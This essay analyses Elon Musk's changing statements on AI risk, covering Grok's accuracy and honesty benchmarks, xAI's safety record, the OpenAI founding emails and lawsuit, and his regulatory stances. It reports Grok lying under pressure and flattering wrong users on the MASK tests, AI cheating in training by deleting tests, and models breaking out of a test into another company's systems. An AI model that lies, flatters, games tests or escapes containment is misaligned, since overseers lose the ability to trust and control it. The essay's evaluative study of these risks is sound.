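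On 10 July, Grok's answer to a user named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for this "idiotic response" and said he would fix it in the morning. The next day Grok's answer was low fertility, which Musk has warned about for years. Both answers are defensible and no fact settles which threat is biggest, so the correction brought Grok closer to Musk's opinion without making it more truthful.

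Researchers have since studied Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, which xAI launched four days before episode #2404 as an alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) opens by comparing how the two encyclopedias report that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a law in April 2019 banning abortion once doctors can detect cardiac activity. Grokipedia's sentence calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". A political text classifier put the probability that the sentence's writer supported conservatives at 0.000005 for Wikipedia and 0.9999996 for Grokipedia.

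The numbers measure how sure the program was, not how biased the sentence is, so they are less damning than they look. DeWine has opposed abortion for decades, so the added phrase is true. The example shows that an encyclopedia can be biased in its choice of true facts, and a standard that requires only truth allows this.

*What Did Elon Change?* (2025), by Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech, compared Grokipedia's citations with Wikipedia's. Grokipedia adapted many of its articles from Wikipedia. The rest were about three times as likely as Wikipedia's articles to cite a source that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable. Those editors have their own biases, and Musk would object to judging Grokipedia by their ratings, but its 42 citations of the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront are hard to defend by any standard.

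### How accurate Grok is

Grok did very badly in an early test of accuracy. In March 2025, just after #2281, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a comparison of eight AI search tools. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. Grok 3 got 94% of them at least partly wrong, against 37% for the best tool, Perplexity. In 154 of the 200 cases, its link led to an error page. The test covered only finding sources, and Grok might have done better on the content of the news.

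Grok 4 was much stronger on general knowledge. On AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions that the firm Artificial Analysis published in November 2025, it answered 39.6% correctly, the highest share of any model at the time. But when it didn't know an answer, it usually guessed. It answered wrongly on 64% of the questions it failed to get right, instead of admitting that it didn't know. The test's index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so Grok 4 scored

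39.6 − (0.64 × 60.4) ≈ 1

on a scale from −100 to 100. That was still one of only three scores above zero.

Millions of people also use Grok to check claims on X. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand studied more than 1.6 million requests for fact-checks by Grok and a rival bot from Perplexity. On a sample of posts that professional fact-checkers had also rated, Grok's verdict matched theirs about 55% of the time and Perplexity's 58%. The professionals agreed with one another only 64% of the time, so Grok did less badly than the 55% suggests. Both bots rated posts by Republicans false more often than posts by Democrats, so Grok was not simply agreeing with Musk's political allies, whatever xAI had done to its prompts.

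The most awkward figures for xAI, whose safety plan rests on truth, are its own. They include results from MASK, a test developed by Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. To distinguish lies from mistakes, the test first establishes what a model believes by asking it neutrally. It then puts the model under pressure to say otherwise, for instance by giving it the job of defending a company, and counts how often it contradicts its belief.

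| Measure reported by xAI | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, with reasoning | Grok 4.1, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 49% | 46% |
| Sycophancy, or agreeing with a user who is wrong | 7% | 19% | 23% |

Grok 4.1 came out in November 2025, less than three weeks after episode #2404. xAI said it made factual errors in about 4% of its answers to ordinary requests for information, down from 12% for an earlier fast model. So Grok was getting more accurate while becoming more willing to say what it didn't believe, although the 2024 model Grok 2 had already lied in 63% of cases when Ren and colleagues tested it. Accuracy and honesty don't always improve together, but Musk had treated them as nearly the same thing when he spoke to Rogan.

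### What xAI promised about safety

xAI published a draft framework for managing risks in February 2025, a week before it released Grok 3. The draft said that it applied only to future models, and the company missed its own deadline, in May, for a finished version. The final *Risk Management Framework* appeared on 20 August. It requires Grok to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. To guard against loss of control, it requires a rate of lying on MASK below 1 in 2.

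xAI's threshold is strange for "maximally truth seeking" AI, because a model can lie under pressure in 49% of cases and still pass, as Grok 4.1 did. But the threshold is a number that outsiders can check, which many safety frameworks lack.

xAI was slow to disclose its safety tests at first. It began selling Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers report those tests, and published one 42 days later. It published Grok 4.1's model card when it released the model.

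The delay angered researchers at rival laboratories. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless". Marks admitted that the other leading companies had problems too, but said they at least tested their models before release and wrote up what they found. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but it had not published the results. Both critics worked for competitors, and OpenAI and Google had recently released models with late or missing reports, but the complaint was accurate when they made it.

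In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies. The institute, which Musk had funded in 2015, has no commercial reason to mark xAI down. xAI got a D, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. No company did well, but xAI was clearly behind the companies it most wanted to beat.

In February 2026 the Verge published accounts from two people who had left xAI. One said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." The other claimed that Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a kind of censorship. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, by the AI blogger thezvi, quoted the article at length. Musk replied on X that everyone's job at xAI was safety and that it was "not some fake department with no power". He added that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams and made the safest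 cars and rockets.

The scandal over images a month earlier makes the anonymous former employees' account easier to believe, though they may hold grudges. Musk's reply didn't address the charge that engineers put changes live without review, which the incidents of 2025 also give reason to suspect. The comparison with SpaceX was also wrong because, as thezvi pointed out, SpaceX has a flight safety team and a mission assurance team.

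### Musk on AI safety in 2026

SpaceX took over xAI at the start of February 2026. The Information's *Inside Musk’s Merger, Palantir’s Impressive Revenue Growth, New Disney CEO* (2026) described the deal as a $250 billion merger. Musk made his fullest remarks on safety that year to interviewers other than Rogan, some of whom pressed him harder.

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel published that month, Musk repeated that people would not control a far more intelligent AI and could only try to give it the right values. Patel pointed out that scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had been rigorous about physics while serving terrible governments. Musk answered that such scientists couldn't escape the system they were in. His answer explains why they served, but in giving it he conceded Patel's point, since being right about physics didn't make their work safe for others.

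Patel then asked about AI that cheats in training, for example by deleting a test instead of passing it. "Reality is the best verifier," Musk said, because nobody can fool physics. Patel replied that an AI could still fool people about what it had done with physics. For example, a rocket engine can work perfectly and still contain something its owners never asked for.

Musk's best answer was to call for a "debugger" that could trace a mistake or an attempt at deception to its origin, down to single neurons in the network if necessary. He praised Anthropic's work on this. Such a tool would help whether or not truth-seeking makes AI kind. He also admitted that his hopes for Grok were "only probabilities".

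By July he was proposing that AI companies check each other. He told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, that people would no longer be in charge of the world in ten years, as Novak (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*. The News International quoted his advice in its headline, *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). The "control crisis" was OpenAI's disclosure, the day after the recording, that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

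Musk suggested that the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks and give each other a week or two with new models before release. In Musk's view, the government should step in only if a company ignored a problem that others had raised, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. He said officials without deep technical understanding would find it hard to judge whether a model was safe to release.

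In 2018 Musk had proposed to Rogan a committee that would give officials an understanding of AI, and in 2021 he had argued against letting the industry oversee itself. He now cited the government's ignorance as a reason for it to step in only if needed. But Britain's AI Security Institute had been testing advanced models for more than two years, which suggests that officials can learn.

Rivals have the skill to find faults and a strong motive to look for them. OpenAI and Anthropic had already tried something similar in 2025, when each tested the other's released models. But rivals may exaggerate a fault to delay a launch, or go easy on each other so that nobody's launch is delayed. xAI had not joined the Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already shared information about threats.

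The proposal got more attention in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned of human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress at the frontier and promised to give outside evaluators desks, access badges and the right to publish what they found. Musk supported the plan within hours and said he would meet the other companies' leaders, Ough (2026) reported in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* He soon narrowed his endorsement, saying he agreed with Amodei about the danger but not with the whole programme of slowing down and regulating, according to *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) from the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻).

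At the All-In Summit in Los Angeles that week, Musk extended his idea to Chinese companies and suggested a shared set of safety tests (Abdullahi, 2026, *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan*). He said companies would no longer be "grading your own homework". He also mocked OpenAI and Anthropic for saying there was a 10% chance that they would wipe out humanity and then asking investors how many shares they wanted. But Musk had told Rogan that the chance of annihilation was 20%, and SpaceX, which included xAI, had also decided to go public.

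Musk had justified building Grok by saying that only a participant could influence the direction of AI. That influence depends partly on how good Grok is, and in 2026 he admitted that it trailed. In August, when SpaceX closed its $60 billion purchase of the coding company Cursor, he told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind" and that he wasn't used to losing, according to Pearl's *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (2026), which cites a report in The Information based on five anonymous insiders. On 10 November he said publicly that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He thought Grok 5 might overtake it within months. He had told Rogan that Grok would push other companies towards the truth by embarrassing them,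 but for the time being Grok was the weaker model and had a record of embarrassing xAI.

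## Competing explanations of the change

In February 2021 Musk told Rogan that AI needed an outside regulator. By October 2023 he was saying that the biggest danger was AI with left-wing values. Commercial interest could explain the change, since by then he had a rival product to sell, and so could his quarrel with the political left. Or he may have followed one plan since 2015, to answer unsafe AI by building a safer competitor. He may also have given up on slowing AI development and decided to compete. More than one of these explanations can be true, so the question is how much each accounts for.

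### Larry Page, Google and the "irony maximizer"

In episode #2281, Musk explained to Rogan why he founds AI companies. According to Musk Wiki, he said he had wanted OpenAI to be "the opposite of Google" because Google "wasn't paying enough attention to AI safety". OpenAI was meant to be open-source and non-profit, but it had become closed and profit-seeking. Sportskeeda reported that he compared this to giving money to protect a rainforest and then finding that someone had cut down and sold the trees. He concluded that reality is "an irony maximizer", in which the most ironic outcome is the most likely.

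Musk had told much the same story in 2023. Fortune (2023) quoted him telling CNBC that Google's profit motive could be dangerous. He also told Tucker Carlson that Google's DeepMind had once controlled about three-quarters of all AI talent, and that OpenAI had turned this "unipolar world" into a bipolar one.

Musk testified in court in April 2026 that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). Musk dated the conversation with Page, Google's co-founder, to 2015. Isaacson places the argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013, and the New York Times places it at his party in July 2015.

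If the July date is right, the quarrel came too late to have prompted the idea for OpenAI. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, had already emailed Musk on 25 May 2015 to suggest a "Manhattan Project for AI". Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk replied, "Probably worth a conversation."

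That exchange is also hard to reconcile with Musk's claim in #2281 that "the whole idea of creating OpenAI was mine", because the written proposal, with its reasoning about Google, came from Altman. The two men may have discussed the idea earlier, and Musk did a great deal to help establish OpenAI. He told the founders to announce $1 billion in commitments and promised to cover whatever others didn't give.

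Musk was partly responsible for the irony he described to Rogan. In November 2015 he doubted the non-profit structure and suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it. In January 2016 another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to him that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk answered "Yup." He can still fairly complain that OpenAI, which he had funded as a charity, went much further than he had agreed to.

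### A safer rival since 2015

These emails, which became public through Musk's lawsuit, are the best evidence that his approach has been consistent. In June 2015 Altman suggested delaying a letter on AI regulation until the new laboratory was under way, so that they could present it as coming from people who were building AI. Musk replied, "Agree on all." He was therefore already planning to build AI while calling for rules almost eight years before he incorporated xAI and signed the pause letter in the same month.

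He also saw the leading company as the threat from the start. In February 2016 he wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". By July 2023 OpenAI had replaced Google as the leading company. Musk said xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI and would build "a good AGI", according to Fortune (2023).

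This explains why Musk builds AI much better than it explains his objections to other companies' AI. In 2015 he objected to concentrated power. In his draft of OpenAI's founding announcement, he called for spreading AI as widely as possible, as "an extension of all individual human wills", and he still spoke to Rogan of "the sum of human will" in 2020. Nothing in the plan concerned left-wing values. xAI has released the weights of some older Grok models, so he hasn't abandoned openness, but in #2404 he placed his hopes in one truthful AI that would shame other developers into improving theirs.

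His example of a chatbot gone wrong changed as well. In April 2016 he cited Microsoft's chatbot, evidently Tay, as proof of how quickly AI "can turn incredibly negative". Internet users had taught Tay to post racist messages and praise Hitler. Seven years later his example was ChatGPT refusing to praise Donald Trump.

### Who was to control OpenAI

Musk's wish to spread power widely didn't stop him from seeking a lot of it. In 2017 OpenAI's founders decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing and began negotiating with him over a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) published many of the messages in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. An intermediary reported that he "sounded fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60% of the shares. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He expected to appoint four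 directors, and the board might grow to 16, which would leave him with

4 ÷ 16 = 25%

of the votes. He called that his minimum comfort level.

Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, didn't trust this promise. On 20 September they told Musk that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They agreed with him that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create an "AGI dictatorship", and for the same reason they didn't want a structure that would let Musk become a dictator. Musk answered that the discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying.

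In January 2018 Musk said that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". According to OpenAI, he proposed moving it into Tesla, and when he left in February he told the staff that he would pursue advanced AI there. Less than seven months later, he described himself to Rogan as a fatalist. That December he said that without dramatic changes, OpenAI's chance of mattering next to Google was "0%. Not 1%."

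OpenAI chose which messages to publish, and wrote the commentary on them, while Musk was suing it. In another post, *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI said he had wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, a detail that comes from OpenAI's side of the conversation. However, Musk's own emails confirm that he wanted control and that he said he intended to give it up. He may have wanted it for profit or because he trusted nobody else with AGI, and the messages fit either motive.

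### What the trial decided

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable mission. He asked the court to remove Altman from the board and to award damages to OpenAI's charitable arm. OpenAI's lawyers answered that he had lost a power struggle and wanted to hurt a competitor. Altman testified that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, however good that person's intentions.

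On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had filed too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Tom's Hardware quoted her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding. She suggested that an appeal would be difficult because timing was a question of fact.

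The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI betrayed its mission, as The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* pointed out, and it is weak evidence for any explanation of Musk's motives. Four weeks later, another federal judge dismissed a suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). That case concerned ordinary business rivalry, with no charity at stake.

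### The commercial explanation

A warning about rivals' values is good advertising for Grok and, unlike a general call to slow down, leaves xAI free to grow. On the podcast, Musk presented the warning and the product together, most obviously in episode #2223, where he went straight from the Gemini story to demonstrating Grok.

His conduct as a businessman supports this reading. He founded xAI as a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for putting profit first. In February 2025, 18 days before #2281 came out, a group he led offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, whose board refused.

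Musk's grievance against OpenAI also predates his complaint about its politics. In messages from 23 October 2022, more than a month before ChatGPT came out, Altman and a colleague puzzled over a complaint from Musk about his early funding. Altman told Musk, "I agree this feels bad", and again offered him shares.

But Musk has sometimes acted against xAI's interests, most clearly over California's SB 1047. According to Quartz, the bill would have required companies that spent more than $100 million developing a model to test it for safety, put safeguards in place and be able to shut it down. The state's attorney general could have taken action if a model caused "severe harm".

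On 26 August 2024, two days before the vote in the state assembly, Musk wrote that California "should probably pass" the bill, though he called this a "tough call" that would upset some people. Fortune (2024) reported that Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, and that the investor Marc Andreessen, Yann LeCun and OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI wanted the federal government to make such rules instead, Fortune reported.

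*Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California's AI bill* (2024) noted that SB 1047 would have covered xAI even if Musk carried out his threat to leave California. A cynic could answer that the bill would have burdened OpenAI too, and that a company trailing its rivals gains from anything that slows the leaders. However, the bill wouldn't have required anyone to stop training models, and its paperwork would probably have been hardest for a young company with few safety staff. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, so Musk's support did him little harm, but he couldn't have counted on a veto when he gave it.

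### Which rules he has supported since

Musk and his companies have generally been friendlier to rules about catastrophic risks than to other AI laws. In July 2025 xAI agreed to sign only the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI. It called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach. In December 2025 it sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. X had already challenged state laws on political deepfakes. *Musk's legal fight against US state AI laws grows* (Miller, 2026) described Musk's record in such cases in California and Minnesota as "mixed success".

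In April 2026 xAI also sued Colorado over a law meant to stop AI from discriminating in important decisions such as hiring and lending. The company argued that the law violated free speech by forcing it to make Grok reflect the state's views on diversity, according to Insurance Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over State's New AI Law* (2026). xAI also complained that a "patchwork" of state rules could "hamper innovation". Musk had warned the governors in 2017 that companies would "squawk" about innovation in this way.

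ChatAI's *xAI vs. Colorado* (2026) reported that the two sides asked the court to pause the case later that month while legislators considered replacing the law.

The Colorado suit is the clearest sign of xAI's position on federal pre-emption, the replacement of state laws with a national rule. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", and the Commerce Department had singled out Colorado, California and New York for scrutiny (The Next Web, 2026). xAI cited federal guidance and executive orders that favour national rules, according to VCPOST's *Elon Musk's xAI Challenges Colorado Law Restricting AI System Development* (2026). OpenAI had made a similar argument against SB 1047, which Musk supported. But lawyers use whatever arguments help win a case, so the suit is weaker evidence of Musk's own opinion than his 2024 post.

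Someone who sincerely feared extinction and considered laws on discrimination and copyright a distraction might choose this combination, and so might a company that wanted to avoid expensive lawsuits over its training data. The two motives conflict only over costly rules meant to prevent catastrophe, which makes SB 1047 especially useful evidence.

In early 2025 Musk was one of Trump's closest advisers, with far more influence than he had had over Obama. This gave him a better opportunity to seek AI regulation than any bill had. He is not known to have asked for the regulator he had wanted since 2017. The administration might well have refused, but his apparent silence is hard to reconcile with his estimate of a 20% chance of annihilation. His proposals in 2026 relied mainly on companies checking each other.

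### The political explanation

The dates favour politics over commerce as the source of the "woke" theme.

| Date | Event | Days from the Twitter purchase |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Musk calls "wokeness" one of the biggest threats to modern civilisation | About 310 before |
| 14 April 2022 | He offers to buy Twitter | 196 before |
| 27 October 2022 | He completes the purchase | 0 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 34 after |
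| 16 December 2022 | He calls training AI to be "woke" deadly | 50 after |
| 9 March 2023 | He incorporates X.AI Corp. | 133 after |

When Musk used the phrase "mind virus" in May 2020, he wasn't yet referring to left-wing ideas. By December 2021 he was using it to attack "wokeness". He hadn't yet bought Twitter, so the purchase can't have given him the idea. He applied the idea to AI 16 days after ChatGPT came out and 83 days before he incorporated xAI. The simplest explanation is that he already opposed "wokeness" and then saw it in a chatbot.

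Musk also had a personal reason. He told Jordan Peterson in July 2024 that he had vowed to destroy the "woke mind virus" after one of his children, from whom he is estranged, came out as transgender. That may help explain why misgendering, rather than taxes or immigration, became his standard example of an AI with bad values.

Part of the change can be explained without a hidden motive. In 2018 no widely used chatbot expressed recognisable opinions about presidents. In late 2022 one did, and researchers soon confirmed that it leaned left. Anyone who disliked those opinions would have had something new to criticise, but few people predicted that the opinions would lead to human extinction.

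Politics can't explain why Musk supported SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote the bill, and Musk had told Rogan that the city's values could destroy humanity. Musk had endorsed Trump six weeks before backing the bill, and the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order on AI. He had also said he would move SpaceX and X out of California because of a state law about transgender pupils. If he had judged AI safety proposals purely by who made them, he would have opposed the bill or ignored it.

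He doesn't always describe the danger in political terms either. He left the politics out at Bletchley Park the day after episode #2054 came out. According to Roytburg, on his first day of testimony in 2026 he said AI "could kill us all" and contrasted *Terminator* with *Star Trek*, much as he might have done in 2018. He seems to have added a political culprit to an older fear, which he still describes in the old way to other audiences.

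### Resignation and the choice to take part

In #2404, Musk described himself as choosing to be a participant rather than a spectator. That choice follows naturally from his fatalism in 2018, and some of his other remarks have the same tone. Hetzner reported that at the launch of Grok 4, Musk said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to a bad outcome and called AI's speed "a little terrifying". In February 2026 Musk told Dwarkesh Patel that he wasn't sure AI was the main risk he worried about, and that what mattered was that intelligence and consciousness survive, ideally including the human kind.

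thezvi read this interview as a sign that Musk was no longer very concerned about whether humans survive, and thought he was looking for ways to justify his actions and sleep at night. That is a guess about a stranger's mind, and Musk told Patel in the same conversation that he was "very pro-human". But caring mainly about the survival of intelligence is a real change from the man whom Page had mocked for favouring his own species.

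The main problem with this explanation is the order of events. Musk first joined the race with OpenAI, when his campaign for regulation had hardly begun, so the campaign's failure can't have been the reason. His despair in 2018 was probably also about OpenAI, which he thought was losing to Google. And even if resignation led him to build an AI, it wouldn't explain why he blamed "woke" programmers.

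His choice between watching and taking part also ignores the effect of one more competitor on the race. Suppose the chance of annihilation is 20%, Grok has a 1 in 5 chance of becoming the AI that matters most, and in that case it halves the danger. Building Grok then lowers the overall risk by

0.2 × 10 = 2 percentage points.

If competition from xAI makes the other companies hurry, and this adds more than 2 points to the risk, Musk has made the world less safe by taking part. These figures are only illustrations, but a participant has to make some such estimate, and Musk didn't give Rogan one. thezvi quoted a reply by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who argued that people can call for an international ban on developing superintelligence instead of hoping that AI finds them worth keeping.

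### Observations that would separate them

An observation helps to decide between two explanations only if one of them made it more likely than the other. For commercial interest and sincere concern, the rule is

new odds = old odds × P(observation | commercial) ÷ P(observation | sincere).

Suppose someone starts out thinking commercial interest is twice as likely as sincerity to explain the change. They guess that Musk would have had a 20% chance of backing SB 1047 if his motives were purely commercial and a 60% chance if he were sincere. His support for the bill changes their odds of commercial interest over sincerity to 2 × 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67, so they should now lean slightly towards sincerity. Another attack on ChatGPT's politics would hardly change the odds, because it is likely under both explanations.

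xAI taking a clear lead would be a much better test. Musk signed the pause letter, backed SB 1047 and welcomed Dario Amodei's plan for outside evaluators while his company was behind, when slowing the leaders could have helped it. If Grok overtook everyone and he still asked for binding limits on the most capable models, commercial interest would look much less important. If he lost interest in limits at that point, it would look much more important.

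The hardest test of the political explanation would be Musk's reaction to a dangerous AI built by a company with conservative values. Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 came close to such a case, and Musk treated it as a technical problem with prompts and training data, not as a step toward extinction. But he might also excuse his own product for commercial reasons, so a right-leaning AI owned by someone else would be a better test.

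Testing whether Musk has really been looking for a safer rival since 2015 would require one that he didn't own. Anthropic is a doubtful candidate because, although he has praised its research, he joked to Patel that the company would turn out "misanthropic". If he gave a safer rival money or computing power without asking for control, that would be strong evidence that he puts safety first. He gave OpenAI money on roughly those terms at the start, but stopped after its other founders refused to let him run it.

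Most of the published emails date from 2015 to 2018, but the "woke" argument appeared between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the registration of X.AI in March 2023. Private messages from those months, if they exist, may be the most useful evidence, because they could show whether Musk began planning a company before or after he decided that ChatGPT's politics were dangerous.
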